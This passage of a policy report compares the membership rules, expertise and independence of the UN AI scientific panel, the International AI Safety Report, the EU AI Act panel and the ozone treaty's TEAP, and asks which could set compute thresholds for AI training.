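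Governments also dispute the panel's estimates. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Replenishment Task Force (Decision XXXVII/6) Members* lists Suely Machado Carvalho of Brazil as a co-chair of the group that estimates how much money developing countries will need to comply. In 2026 the group estimated between $1.28 billion and $1.76 billion for 2027–2029. The US called the scenarios "maximalist", and Australia said the last round of funding had far exceeded needs. Indonesia, Türkiye, China and Lebanon wanted funding to match the needs TEAP had identified.

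Donors and recipients took opposing positions even though the panel was balanced. The parties made progress by asking the task force to rerun the estimate with other assumptions and with spending data from the past six years. The task force had also built a calculation tool that lets governments see how the total changes with the assumptions. The tool would be worth copying for a compute threshold, where the choice of assumptions can matter even more.

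### Why balance was easier here

The ozone treaty had a wider pool of experts than an AI panel would. Refrigerators, foams, fumigants and inhalers are used almost everywhere, so engineers, farmers' advisers and doctors in developing countries know them first-hand. The refrigeration committee, which covers the most widespread of these technologies, has 42 members and lists no missing skills. Compute forecasting has no comparable base of practitioners, so an AI panel with a half-and-half rule would have far fewer candidates to choose from.

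In 1990 the parties also set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra costs developing countries face in complying with the protocol. Its 2023 replenishment, of just under $1 billion, was the largest so far. The fund's projects gave local specialists practical experience with substitutes, and probably gave governments a reason to nominate them. The secretariat pays travel costs for panel and committee members from developing countries, but only occasionally for others. Many experts from rich countries now struggle to get to meetings because their governments and employers no longer pay. A compute panel could widen its membership through training programmes, but it would also have to pay for members' time and travel, whichever country they came from.

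The third advantage was that many substitutes were already on sale. When the halons committee reviewed exemption requests, it could point to working alternatives, which a fire engineer in Cairo could judge as well as one in London. Expert advice achieves less where no substitute exists. For example, aircraft designs now in production will need halon 1301 for at least another 50 years, well after the committee expects supplies to run out.

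A better coolant makes it easier for countries to give up an ozone-depleting one, but a more efficient training method weakens a compute threshold, so the panel has to lower it again. Developing-country experts on TEAP could often tell their governments about cheaper ways to comply, while members of a compute panel would mostly have to report tighter limits.

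## The UN scientific panel on AI

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members, no more than two of whom may share a nationality. This balance rule is stricter than those governments had written for climate or ozone, and the panel is the first global AI panel with a nationality cap. It does not advise on compute thresholds. It publishes an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, which must draw on existing research and may not prescribe policy. By the autumn of 2026 the panel had its members, had been through a disputed vote and had published its first report.

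### How the cap came back

Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations, during which the limits on panel membership changed twice. The June 2025 draft of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* capped each nationality at two members. The July draft removed that cap and capped each affiliation at two instead. The General Assembly adopted the final text, which includes both caps, by consensus on 26 August as Resolution 79/325.

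| | Same nationality | Same affiliation | Nominations by governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| June draft | At most two | No limit | Due consideration |
| July draft | No limit | At most two | Not mentioned |
| Resolution 79/325 | At most two | At most two | Due consideration |

Negotiators removed government nominations and the nationality cap from the text together and later restored them together, so the two were probably part of the same bargain. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to have more say in nominating experts and a loose role in guiding the panel's administration. Rich countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. The July draft was closer to the rich countries' position, and the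 final text was closer to the bloc's. The drafts include no reasons for the changes, so the link between the two provisions is inferred from the timing.

The July draft also introduced a softer provision, kept in the final text, that selectors should consider candidates from countries at varying levels of technological development, including developing countries. The resolution sets no minimum share for developing countries or for women, but one co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one.

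The ozone panel's rules set no maximum number of members per employer. The AI panel's resolution addresses that gap with an affiliation cap but does not define an affiliation.

### From 2,600 applications to 40 members

The UN ran an open call from 25 September to 31 October 2025. It received over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. That is about 65 applications per seat, compared with 5.7 nominees per seat for the IPCC's seventh assessment. The comparison makes the UN panel look slightly more selective than it was, because a government or observer organisation had already chosen each IPCC nominee.

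Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 names, and the General Assembly voted on the list as a whole. The selection criteria were expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and geographical and gender balance.

The panel has 19 women and 21 men. Its share of women (47.5%) is slightly higher than the share among the IPCC's current authors (46%) and far higher than the share among American AI researchers (28%). Like the IPCC, the UN used no numerical quota. The large pool of applicants probably helped, but the FAQ doesn't give the number of women who applied.

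The panel's 40 members come from 37 countries, although the cap of two members per country required at least 20. Only the US, China and Germany reached the cap. It may have kept out a third American or Chinese member, but the general instruction to balance geography seems to have shaped the panel much more.

Developing countries have 21 of the panel's 40 members, or 53%, if they are defined as all countries in Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, and Asia (including Türkiye) except Japan, South Korea and Israel. Africa has eight members, or 20%, a larger share than it has at the IPCC or on the ozone treaty's TEAP.

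### Two Americans, eleven American employers

The official list, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members*, gives each member's country and a short biography. It lists two members under the United States, Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer of the University of Colorado Boulder. Nine members listed under other countries also have an American employer:

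| Member | Listed under | American employer |
|---|---|---|
| Joëlle Barral | France | Google DeepMind |
| Adji Bousso Dieng | Senegal | Princeton University |
| Hoda Heidari | Iran | Carnegie Mellon University |
| Aleksandra Korolova | Latvia | Princeton University |
| Maximilian Nickel | Germany | Meta |
| Alvitta Ottley | Saint Kitts and Nevis | Washington University in St. Louis |
| Maria Ressa | Philippines | Columbia University |
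| Silvio Savarese | Italy | Salesforce, Stanford University |
| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Ethiopia | Microsoft |

Of the 40 members, 11, or 28%, have an American employer, and two of those 11 counted as American under the cap. The total depends on what counts as an American job. It falls from 11 to eight without Barral, who is based in Paris at a company with headquarters in London and an American parent; Tadesse, who leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya; and Ressa, who co-founded the news site Rappler and won the Nobel Peace Prize as a journalist. It rises from 11 to 13 with Tuka Alhanai, who works at New York University's Abu Dhabi campus, and Bilal Mateen of PATH, a health non-profit from Seattle.

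China has no such gap. It has two nationals on the panel, and no member listed under another country names a Chinese employer. Britain has one national, Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics, but Anna Korhonen, listed under Finland, runs a research centre at Cambridge. A government worried about American influence would find the panel much less balanced by workplace than by nationality, though one that wanted American expertise could be pleased for the same reason.

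The African seats have the same problem as the IPCC's. Of the eight African members, four are professors at universities on other continents: Dieng at Princeton, Rita Orji in Canada, Mennatallah El-Assady in Switzerland and Tegawendé Bissyandé in Luxembourg. Only two, Vukosi Marivate in Pretoria and Joyce Nakatumba Nabende in Kampala, list a post at an African university. Tadesse works for Microsoft, and Awa Bousso Dramé heads a company called CoastGIS. Members who work abroad can still have ties to home. Bissyandé, for example, co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso.

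At least two universities reached the panel's cap of two members per affiliation. Princeton's members are listed under Senegal and Latvia, and ETH Zurich's under Egypt and Germany. Without the cap, a single university could have filled many seats with people of different nationalities.

The selectors evidently read "affiliation" narrowly. ELLIS (2026), a European network of AI researchers, announced that four of its researchers, all of different nationalities, were on the panel. A limit per company also does little to limit an industry. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at big American technology companies. Judging by their biographies, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Salesforce employ one each, and the cap of two per company would have allowed eight.

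When the UN announced the panel's members in early February 2026, *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026), in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, described Barral as a French national and a senior director at Google's DeepMind.

### Who on the panel knows about compute

None of the 40 biographies mentions forecasting compute or measuring algorithmic efficiency, though some members have done related work. Jian Wang founded Alibaba Cloud, which rents out computing power, and now directs Zhejiang Lab in China. Leslie Teo leads SEA-LION, an open-source language model for Southeast Asia, and probably knows how many chips and how much time a training run takes. Barral, Nickel and Savarese work for companies that train large models, but their biographies describe work on healthcare, AI governance and AI agents.

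The biographies are weak evidence because they range from one sentence to five. Yoshua Bengio's leaves out the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs. Kumar's leaves out parallel computing, the technique behind supercomputers, though Kumar co-wrote a textbook on it. Haitao Song's doesn't name an employer or research field, and Carlos Coello Coello's lists a 1996 doctorate but no current post.

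Publications are a better test, and they support the same conclusion. No leading author from the earlier count of twelve publications on compute, efficiency and verification is on the panel.

The nationality cap is unlikely to be the main reason the panel has no compute forecasters. The panel has to cover health, education, jobs, human rights, children and the environment as well as the technology, so any compute forecaster who applied was competing for a seat with linguists and scholars of children's rights. Nobody outside the UN knows whether any applied. A treaty body with a narrower job would choose different people from the same applicants.

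The resolution also lets the panel consult outside experts informally, and neither cap applies to them. Consulting them would be the quickest way to bring in compute forecasters, but the panel would then depend on people whom no balance rule covers, as the IPCC does with its Contributing Authors. Even with outside experts, the panel could not assess a threshold that also covered training runs by armed forces, because the resolution restricts its work to non-military AI.

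### What the first report measures

The members first met on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. In those four months they held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. Three editors from the United Nations University and nine rapporteurs from other UN bodies helped draft the report.

The United Nations report has four charts or maps based on data, and three of them come from Epoch AI:

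| Subject | What the data show | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best scores on difficult tests | On FrontierMath, a mathematics test, 19% in January 2025 and 88% in 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Pace of progress | Epoch's capability index rose 8.1 points a year until April 2024 and 15.3 a year since | Epoch AI, METR |
| Spending and revenue | Capital spending by five American companies rises from about $150 billion in 2023 to a projected $770 billion in 2026 | Epoch AI |
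| Languages | How much AI data and how many models exist for each country's languages | EquATE |

The second chart also uses data from METR, an evaluation group that measures the length of the software tasks AI agents can finish alone. That length had been doubling every 6.6 months, but since October 2024 it has doubled about every 4.6 months. The panel took even this series from an Epoch AI web page. The report's model counts also come from Epoch's list, so a single American non-profit, Epoch, supplied most of the report's numbers on the pace and scale of AI development.

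The report attributes recent progress partly to new training techniques and to models using more compute when they answer. It does not estimate how fast gains in algorithmic efficiency are reducing the compute needed for a fixed capability, or how fast training compute is growing. It therefore gave no figure for either trend that a government could have used to lower a compute threshold in July 2026.

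The panel could have included an estimate of efficiency gains without doing new research, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published earlier in the year under the same chair, already gave a yearly range. The panel also does not list efficiency among its evidence gaps or among the subjects it has named for shorter briefs, which include the environment, child safety, space and financial markets. It can still add to the list of briefs, and it says it will take on new tasks from governments.

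The panel finds that evaluation expertise, computing infrastructure and data are "concentrated where AI is built". Most UN members therefore depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own systems, and government experts mostly see the results developers choose to share. A compute panel would start with the same disadvantage unless its treaty gave it access to training records.

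The members' range of backgrounds shows more clearly in other parts of the report. At least nine of the 40 wrote or co-wrote works in its reference list, on subjects including African languages, children's online lives, clinical AI in Kenya and human oversight. Korhonen co-wrote the study behind the estimate that over 1,000 languages have the foundations for inclusion in AI systems. A box in the report describes machine translations into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned smallpox into syphilis and intravenous antibiotics into insecticides.

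A panel drawn mainly from American laboratories would have been less likely to cover that. This gives some support to the claim that a more diverse panel notices more, though nobody can compare the report with one by a different panel. The panel had no compute specialists and took its figures on compute from outsiders.

### The vote of 117 to two

On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining (UNRIC, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, 2026). The other 72 of the UN's 193 members are not in the tally. The Assembly normally makes such appointments without a vote, but the United States asked for a recorded one.

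The American delegate objected to the panel "as currently constituted" and called both it and the annual governance dialogue set up by the same resolution a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The delegate argued that the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to regulate or stifle technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The phrase "as currently constituted" may hint at the membership, but the reported reasons all concern the UN's authority, so a third or fourth American member would probably not have changed the vote. The US had let the resolution pass by consensus six months earlier.

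Ukraine's complaint was about the expert nominated by Russia. Its delegate said that he had close links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, and that this raised serious concerns about a conflict of interest. The Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, is a managing director at Sberbank and chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics, according to the official biography. A nationality cap does not affect which people fill a country's seats. Ukraine supported the panel itself and was among the countries on whose behalf Cyprus welcomed the appointments.

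Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. It recalled the bloc's demand for developing countries to have a fair part in shaping AI governance, and regretted the call for a vote. China wanted the panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue. Mexico praised the "solid balance" of disciplines, regions and levels of technological development.

The UK delegate said that the panel's legitimacy would depend on trust in its independence, rigour and integrity, and in its ability to reflect diverse perspectives. The delegate urged members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures.

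The result shows broad support for a balanced panel, but it is a weak test of political acceptance. Governments were voting on names, five months before the panel had any findings they could object to, and those in favour gave nothing up. A compute panel would ask governments to accept smaller training runs, and the burden would fall mostly on the US, the largest country to vote no. Under MIRI's draft treaty, the US could veto any lasting change to the threshold, so the support of 117 other governments could not override its refusal.

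### Disputes over independence

Governments disagreed about the panel's independence from states, but they widely agreed that it should be independent of technology companies. Oweke doubts that it can be, because four of its members work for American technology companies. Governments also wanted to keep the UN itself at a distance. Oweke writes that they were unwilling to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and preferred to draw on the wider UN system. That office nevertheless coordinates the secretariat, with staff from other UN agencies. According to the panel's FAQ, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the findings do not need UN review or approval.

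A week after the report appeared, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that it had not established the panel's independence. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, make several complaints:

- The panel has not published members' declarations of interest. The resolution requires candidates to disclose conflicts but does not require anyone to make the disclosures public.
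- The report names its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions.
- It warns that developers test their own systems, yet relies on "developer-produced and developer-adjacent evidence", including benchmark scores and the doubling time for agents' tasks.
- It presents a broad consensus, with a note that no member has to endorse every point, and does not set out where members disagreed.

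They write that none of this is evidence of capture and that they do not doubt the members' integrity. One of the five, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel.

The first complaint is the strongest, because the ozone treaty's secretariat already publishes its experts' declarations without obvious harm. The complaint about evidence is also fair, but less so, because the doubling time comes from METR, which does not develop the models it tests. The larger problem is that few other organisations produce such measurements, so a panel that rejected them would have little to report.

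The last complaint would matter most for a compute panel. Published estimates of efficiency gains differ widely, and a text that played down the differences would leave out what governments most need to know. The UK asked for published procedures in February, and in July Tucker and colleagues were still asking how members settle disagreements.

The dispute grew in September, when Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, a Byline Times investigation, that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose products it assesses. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged conflicts. Public declarations of interest would have let readers judge how serious such ties were. Neither of the panel's caps covers donors, so a compute panel would need a separate rule on funding.

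### Arguments over the cap

Amaj Rahimi-Midani, an environmental scientist who founded the company Poseidon-AI, criticised the cap two weeks after the resolution passed. Rahimi-Midani (2025) warned in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue* that the cap might exclude world-class experts, especially those with two nationalities or several institutional ties, and still let powerful states quietly influence appointments. If people saw the selection as political, the panel could lose credibility before its first report.

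The point about dual nationals is sound, since the resolution does not explain which nationality counts. The UN has not published enough to judge whether the cap excluded anyone outstanding. With 65 applications per seat and a broad subject, the selectors could probably replace almost anyone they turned away. That would not hold for a compute panel choosing from a few dozen people.

Rahimi-Midani cites Iran's declaration that the choice of experts "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States" and reports that other governments quietly agreed. A cap cannot prevent a government from promoting a loyal candidate, but it limits the damage because no government can fill more than a twentieth of the seats.

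The same article raises the concern that gender balance could become a formality. The UN met the numerical part of the aim, and one of the two co-chairs is a woman. The IPCC needed surveys to find out whether women had equal influence on its text, and the UN panel has not published one.

The UN cites the cap as part of its case that the panel is neutral. In its FAQ, it answers the question of whether the panel represents any country's interests by saying that the members come from all five UN regions, with no more than two of any nationality. Guterres said in a statement quoted by Euronews (2026) that the panel would let all member states, "regardless of their technological capacity", engage on an equal footing. On the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, he describes the panel's science as "drawn from every region, and available to every government".

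This is a reasonable defence for a panel that informs governments. Most governments have no AI institute of their own and would otherwise rely on briefings from companies or more powerful states. It is harder to show that the cap of two, rather than the general aim of balance, earned their trust. The selectors went well beyond what the cap required, and the speeches that praised the panel's balance did not single it out.

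While governments were still negotiating, Morse, Trager and Lall's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) drew on lessons from earlier bodies to propose an alternative design. The version for UN negotiators, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), proposed that an expert committee draft the annual report and a separate advisory council review it. Working groups would report twice a year, with extra reports on urgent topics. Separating drafting from review was meant to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy.

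Working groups that report twice a year would suit a falling compute threshold better than an annual report. The split has the same weakness for a compute panel as the two-level commission that Ho, Barnhart and colleagues proposed, though that weakness would be smaller if each region had at least one person on the expert committee who could rerun the estimate.

Governments can reopen these questions in 2027, when the General Assembly reviews the digital agreement that led to the panel and may decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference. The members' terms run until February 2029, and the panel's next annual report is due in time for a meeting in New York in May 2027.

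## The International AI Safety Report and the EU's AI expert panel

The UN panel applies its balance rules to the 40 people who produce its reports. Two other bodies keep balance and technical work further apart. A team chosen for expertise writes the International AI Safety Report, and governments' nominees can comment on it. The European Union's AI Act sets national quotas for a panel of 60, but only about three members work on each task.

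### A chair with the final say

Governments at the November 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned the Report as a shared summary of research on advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, chairs it. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short statement of principles and procedures, sets out the rules for the first edition. The chair appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers, and has the final say on the Report's scope and wording. The Report does not make policy recommendations.

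The UN and the countries at the summit could each nominate one person to an Expert Advisory Panel. The panel meets at least twice for each report and comments on the drafts. The chair and the secretariat try to reach consensus with its members, but if they fail, the chair decides. Members who still disagree may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The interim report of May 2024, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), has a page for these views.

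Under the procedures, experts should have a breadth of views and, "where relevant", a diversity of backgrounds. The procedures set no goal for gender balance, no share for developing countries and no nationality cap for the writers. The advisory panel is geographically balanced only because the British government invited a wide range of countries to the summit.

### Who writes and who advises

For the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (an economic organisation of mostly rich countries) each nominated an adviser. Fourteen of the 29 countries, or 48%, are developing countries by the definition used for the UN panel. Three of them are African: Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda.

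The writers are a much narrower group. The 2026 edition lists 33 writers besides the chair (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The next table sorts them, and the 16 writers of the 2024 interim report, by the country where their institution is based.

| Country of institution | 2024 interim report | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 10 | 11 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 11 |
| Canada | 1 | 2 |
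| Germany | 1 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 2 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 2 | 1 |
| Switzerland | 1 | 0 |
| Netherlands | 0 | 1 |
| Independent or not placed | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | **16** | **33** |

The American share fell from 63% to 33%, mostly because the team added people at British institutions. Of the 33 writers in 2026, only Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI in Beijing works for an institution in a developing country. The senior advisers are slightly more spread out, with four of the 24 at universities in Brazil, Chile and China. The writers' nationalities are probably more varied than their workplaces.

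The obvious criticism of the Report's representativeness is that developing countries supply almost half of the national advisers but about 3% of the writers. Bengio accepted a milder version of this in 2024, writing that the first attempt had no doubt failed to capture some perspectives. The 2026 edition leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, which the 2025 edition covered, and concentrates on risks from the most capable models. This leaves room for the UN panel to cover those subjects, but a more international team would probably have had more to add on them.

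More than half of the 31 advisers named in July 2025 on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page were officials, not working researchers. Türkiye's nominee, for example, was a ministry's director general for foreign relations, and the American nominee was a government lawyer. The British government expects advisers to "share and promote" the findings in their own countries, which officials are well placed to do. On a compute panel, though, few of them could rerun an efficiency estimate, so most would have to take the writers' figures on trust.

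### Compute in the 2026 edition

Epoch AI has had a researcher on both writing teams, Tamay Besiroglu in 2024 and Anson Ho in 2026. The two led the standard study of algorithmic efficiency. Two more Epoch researchers, Jaime Sevilla and Jean-Stanislas Denain, informally reviewed the 2026 edition. The team therefore had first-hand knowledge of the estimates, but some of the people best able to find mistakes in them had also helped to produce them. The report does not list who wrote each passage, so Ho may not have written those on compute.

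The Report puts yearly growth at 5x for training compute and 2x to 6x for efficiency. Together, these rates imply that the effective compute of developers' largest training runs grows 10x to 30x a year.

Bengio and colleagues also write that more of the recent gains come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, such as letting the model use more computing power when it answers. They think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow because of shortages of data or energy, continue at its current rate, or speed up sharply if AI systems begin to accelerate AI research.

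The Report's efficiency range would lower a 10^25 threshold to between 5 × 10^24 and 1.7 × 10^24 after one year. The range excludes MIRI's estimates of 16x and 60x, which came out only about two months before the Report. Unlike a literature review, which can report a range, a compute panel has to recommend a single number. Under the Report's procedures, Bengio would choose that number. Governments that let him settle the wording of a summary are unlikely to let him decide how much compute their companies may use.

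The Report is produced at the speed a compute panel would need. Two shorter updates came out between the 2025 and 2026 editions because the field was changing so quickly, whereas an IPCC assessment takes several years.

### The missing American adviser

The United States had a seat on the advisory panel from the start. Saif Khan of the Commerce Department held it in 2024, and Abby Warren, a lawyer in the same department, was still on the list in July 2025. The 2026 edition lists no American on the panel. When it was published, Bengio said the US had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version.

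The reason is not public, and the Commerce Department did not answer a request for comment. The US may have objected to the content, but its general withdrawal from international bodies seems a more likely reason. In January 2026 the US left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization, and in February it voted against the UN panel's membership.

This probably did little harm to the report's text. A third of the writers worked at American institutions, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that reviewed the draft. The chair appoints the writers, so a government that leaves the advisory panel cannot withdraw its country's experts, whereas it could withdraw them from the ozone treaty's TEAP.

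The procedures also gave the US little reason to stay, because an adviser can comment or add a footnote but cannot block anything. According to the UK government (2025), Britain provides the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a long-term international home. The British Crown owns the copyright. A country that distrusted the UK would have some grounds for seeing the Report as a British project, although China has kept its seat.

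### The EU panel's rules

The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP does. These developers must notify the European Commission, evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attackers. Article 68 sets up a scientific panel to support the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these duties. The panel must have fair gender and geographic representation.

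The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) turns that phrase into exact rules:

- The panel has no more than 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms.
- Each of the 27 EU countries, and each of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, has at least one national on the panel and no more than three.
- Nationals of those 30 countries fill at least four-fifths of the seats, so a panel of 60 can have at most 12 people from elsewhere.
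- The Commission ensures gender balance "to the extent possible". If two candidates are equally qualified, it must prefer the one from the under-represented gender.
- Members must be independent of AI developers. They cannot work for one, or have a contract with one that could affect their judgement.

The minimum of one expert per country does not apply if a country has no qualified applicant or if meeting it would leave gaps in the panel's expertise.

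Member states pushed for the national quotas, according to Kai Zenner's *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025). They had leverage because the regulation needed their approval. Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, doubted that every small country had an expert ready for such a new field, and gave Malta and Cyprus as examples. He wanted the Commission to use the exceptions and pick specialists. He wrote that earlier European expert groups had been full of generalists, with mixed results.

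The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, defended the quotas in its *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024). It argued that one to three people per country was fair and still left many seats for the best candidates from anywhere. The minimum fills only 30 of the 60 seats, which supports this argument. The institute also wanted the regulation to require enough technical expertise to evaluate advanced models. The final text requires only "adequate" expertise, and gives applied sectors, fundamental rights and equality as examples of relevant fields.

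The independence rule limits the panel's technical expertise more than the quotas do because, unlike TEAP's rules, it excludes current industry staff and their inside knowledge. Former staff can apply to the EU panel, but they must declare their jobs and consulting work from the past five years. Zenner points out that many of the best researchers have grants or testing contracts from AI companies, and would accept them on the panel if enough other members had no such ties.

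The regulation partly makes up for the loss of inside knowledge by giving the panel a way to get documents. If a third of the members agree, the member leading a task can ask the AI Office to have the Commission request information from a developer. The office has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate. Only the members working on that task may see the documents. These could include the developer's own compute records, which the Report's writers have no power to request.

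### The 60 members

The Commission named the members on 1 June 2026, in the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). This is how the published list compares with the rules:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| At most 60 members | 60 |
| One to three nationals from each of 30 countries | All except Liechtenstein have at least one; seven countries have three |
| At least four-fifths from those 30 countries | 49 members, or 82% |
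| Gender balance as far as possible | About 25 women, or 42%, judging by first names |

The other 11 are two Americans, two Britons, two Canadians and one member each from Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine. The cap of three probably had some effect, because Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden all reached it. Every EU country got a seat, so the Commission did not use either exception for any of them.

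As on the other panels, members' nationality is a poor guide to where they work. The members listed under Ireland, Italy and Spain include three from one research centre at Cambridge, outside the EU, according to the University of Cambridge's *Centre for the Future of Intelligence AI panel members announced*. The members nominated one of the three, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, as chair. Mantas Mazeika, listed under Lithuania, works at the Center for AI Safety in the United States (CAIS, 2026). The rules do not limit how many members can come from one institution or network, and ten of the 60 are affiliated with the research network ELLIS.

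The members' expertise in compute is harder to judge. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) listed eight areas of expertise, including "compute measurements and thresholds", and candidates needed only one of them. The Commission says the chosen members cover compute measurement. No leading author from the earlier count of twelve works on compute is on the panel, though some members have probably done related work.

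Ten members of the EU panel also worked on the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. Bengio chaired the Report, two were writers, one was a senior adviser and six were informal reviewers. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel. Governments that asked the EU panel for a second opinion on the Report would be consulting many of the same people.

The quotas matter less once the panel starts work. For each task, the Commission consults the chair and may appoint a rapporteur to lead it and two contributors. It chooses them for expertise and availability, checks for conflicts of interest, and does not have to balance the three by country or gender. It pays them when the AI Office has requested the task, whereas IPCC authors and TEAP members work unpaid. A member with a national seat who knows little about compute would not have to draft an opinion on it, but could still vote on whether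 to issue a formal warning.

### Who can change the 10^25 threshold

The Commission has the power to change the threshold, and the European Commission's *Article 51* requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for instance because algorithms have improved. It does this through a delegated act, which does not require a new law. The European Commission's *Article 97* requires it first to consult experts chosen by each member state. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents member states' governments, can then block the act by objecting. The scientific panel can give advice, but neither article gives it a formal role in changing the threshold.

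The EU panel's strongest power, under the European Commission's *Article 90*, is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. At least 31 of the 60 members must agree, and the office has two weeks to decide what to do. The Commission can then apply the stricter duties to a model even if it took less than 10^25 FLOP to train.

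The alert lets the EU deal with an efficient but dangerous model without first changing the threshold. A compute treaty could copy the alert, but it would be less useful there, because a ban on training is meant to prevent such a model from being built.

So far, the pressure in Europe has been to raise the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher one to ease the burden on their companies, according to Luca Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). Bengio and other experts also supported a revision, and a way for developers to rebut the presumption of risk. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that, by April 2026, tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 FLOP within months and the Commission had still not committed to an update. The consolidated law of July 2026 still sets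 the threshold at 10^25 FLOP.

### The study the Commission obtained

The Commission already had expert advice on the threshold a year before the panel was appointed. Its Joint Research Centre had assembled the pool of 15 outside experts, who produced six studies by June 2025. The editors describe the pool's expertise and backgrounds as diverse but do not mention any nationality rule. None of the four people who wrote the compute study, including Lennart Heim and Jaime Sevilla, is on the scientific panel, but José Hernández-Orallo, who led an earlier internal study on general-purpose models for the centre, is a member.

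The study explains why the EU threshold may need to rise when a treaty's would fall. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny. They advise against using it to track a fixed level of capability, which becomes harder as algorithms grow more efficient. If the largest training runs grow fivefold in a year, a threshold that follows them has to rise from 10^25 to about 5 × 10^25. If efficiency improves sixfold in the same year, a threshold that blocks a fixed capability has to fall to about 1.7 × 10^24, which is about 30 times lower.

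So the same estimates can justify moving a threshold in either direction, depending on its purpose. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that science alone cannot settle questions such as which models the threshold should cover. They propose regular reviews, with continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups, and say they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier.

The Commission quickly got some of the field's leading specialists by paying for outside expertise, but it remained free to ignore their advice. The study does not represent the Commission's position, and governments did not choose its authors. More than a year later, the threshold had not changed.

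### Which arrangement suits a compute panel

The International AI Safety Report has more expertise in compute forecasting than the EU panel. Its chair could appoint Besiroglu and then Ho without weighing their nationality against anyone else's. The EU panel is better placed to check developers' figures because it can request documents and assign each task to the members who know most about it. But it is unclear how many members know much about compute, and the Commission used outsiders for its main study.

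The EU arrangement gives European governments much more reason to accept the result. Each has a national on the panel, they approved the rules for selecting its members, and they can object to a new threshold through the Council. The Commission also publishes the members' declarations of interest, which the UN panel has not done. Governments outside Europe have few of these reasons to accept it. The EU's rules apply to American and Chinese models sold in Europe, but the panel has only two Americans and one Chinese member.

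The Report is open to many more countries, but acceptance is a weak test because signing does not commit a government to anything. The US still declined to sign, and better balance among the advisers would not have solved that because the US already had a seat.

Morse and colleagues propose something between the two for the UN: experts would draft, and a separate advisory council could add dissenting footnotes or change the wording by a two-thirds vote on each amendment. The footnotes would suit a compute panel, but the power to amend would be risky. If two-thirds of governments could rewrite an efficiency estimate, they could loosen or tighten the threshold and present the result as a scientific finding. It would be safer to let governments comment on the estimate, publish their objections beside it, and have them vote openly on the threshold. The EU similarly separates the experts' advice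 from the delegated act.

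## Programmes that train experts from under-represented countries

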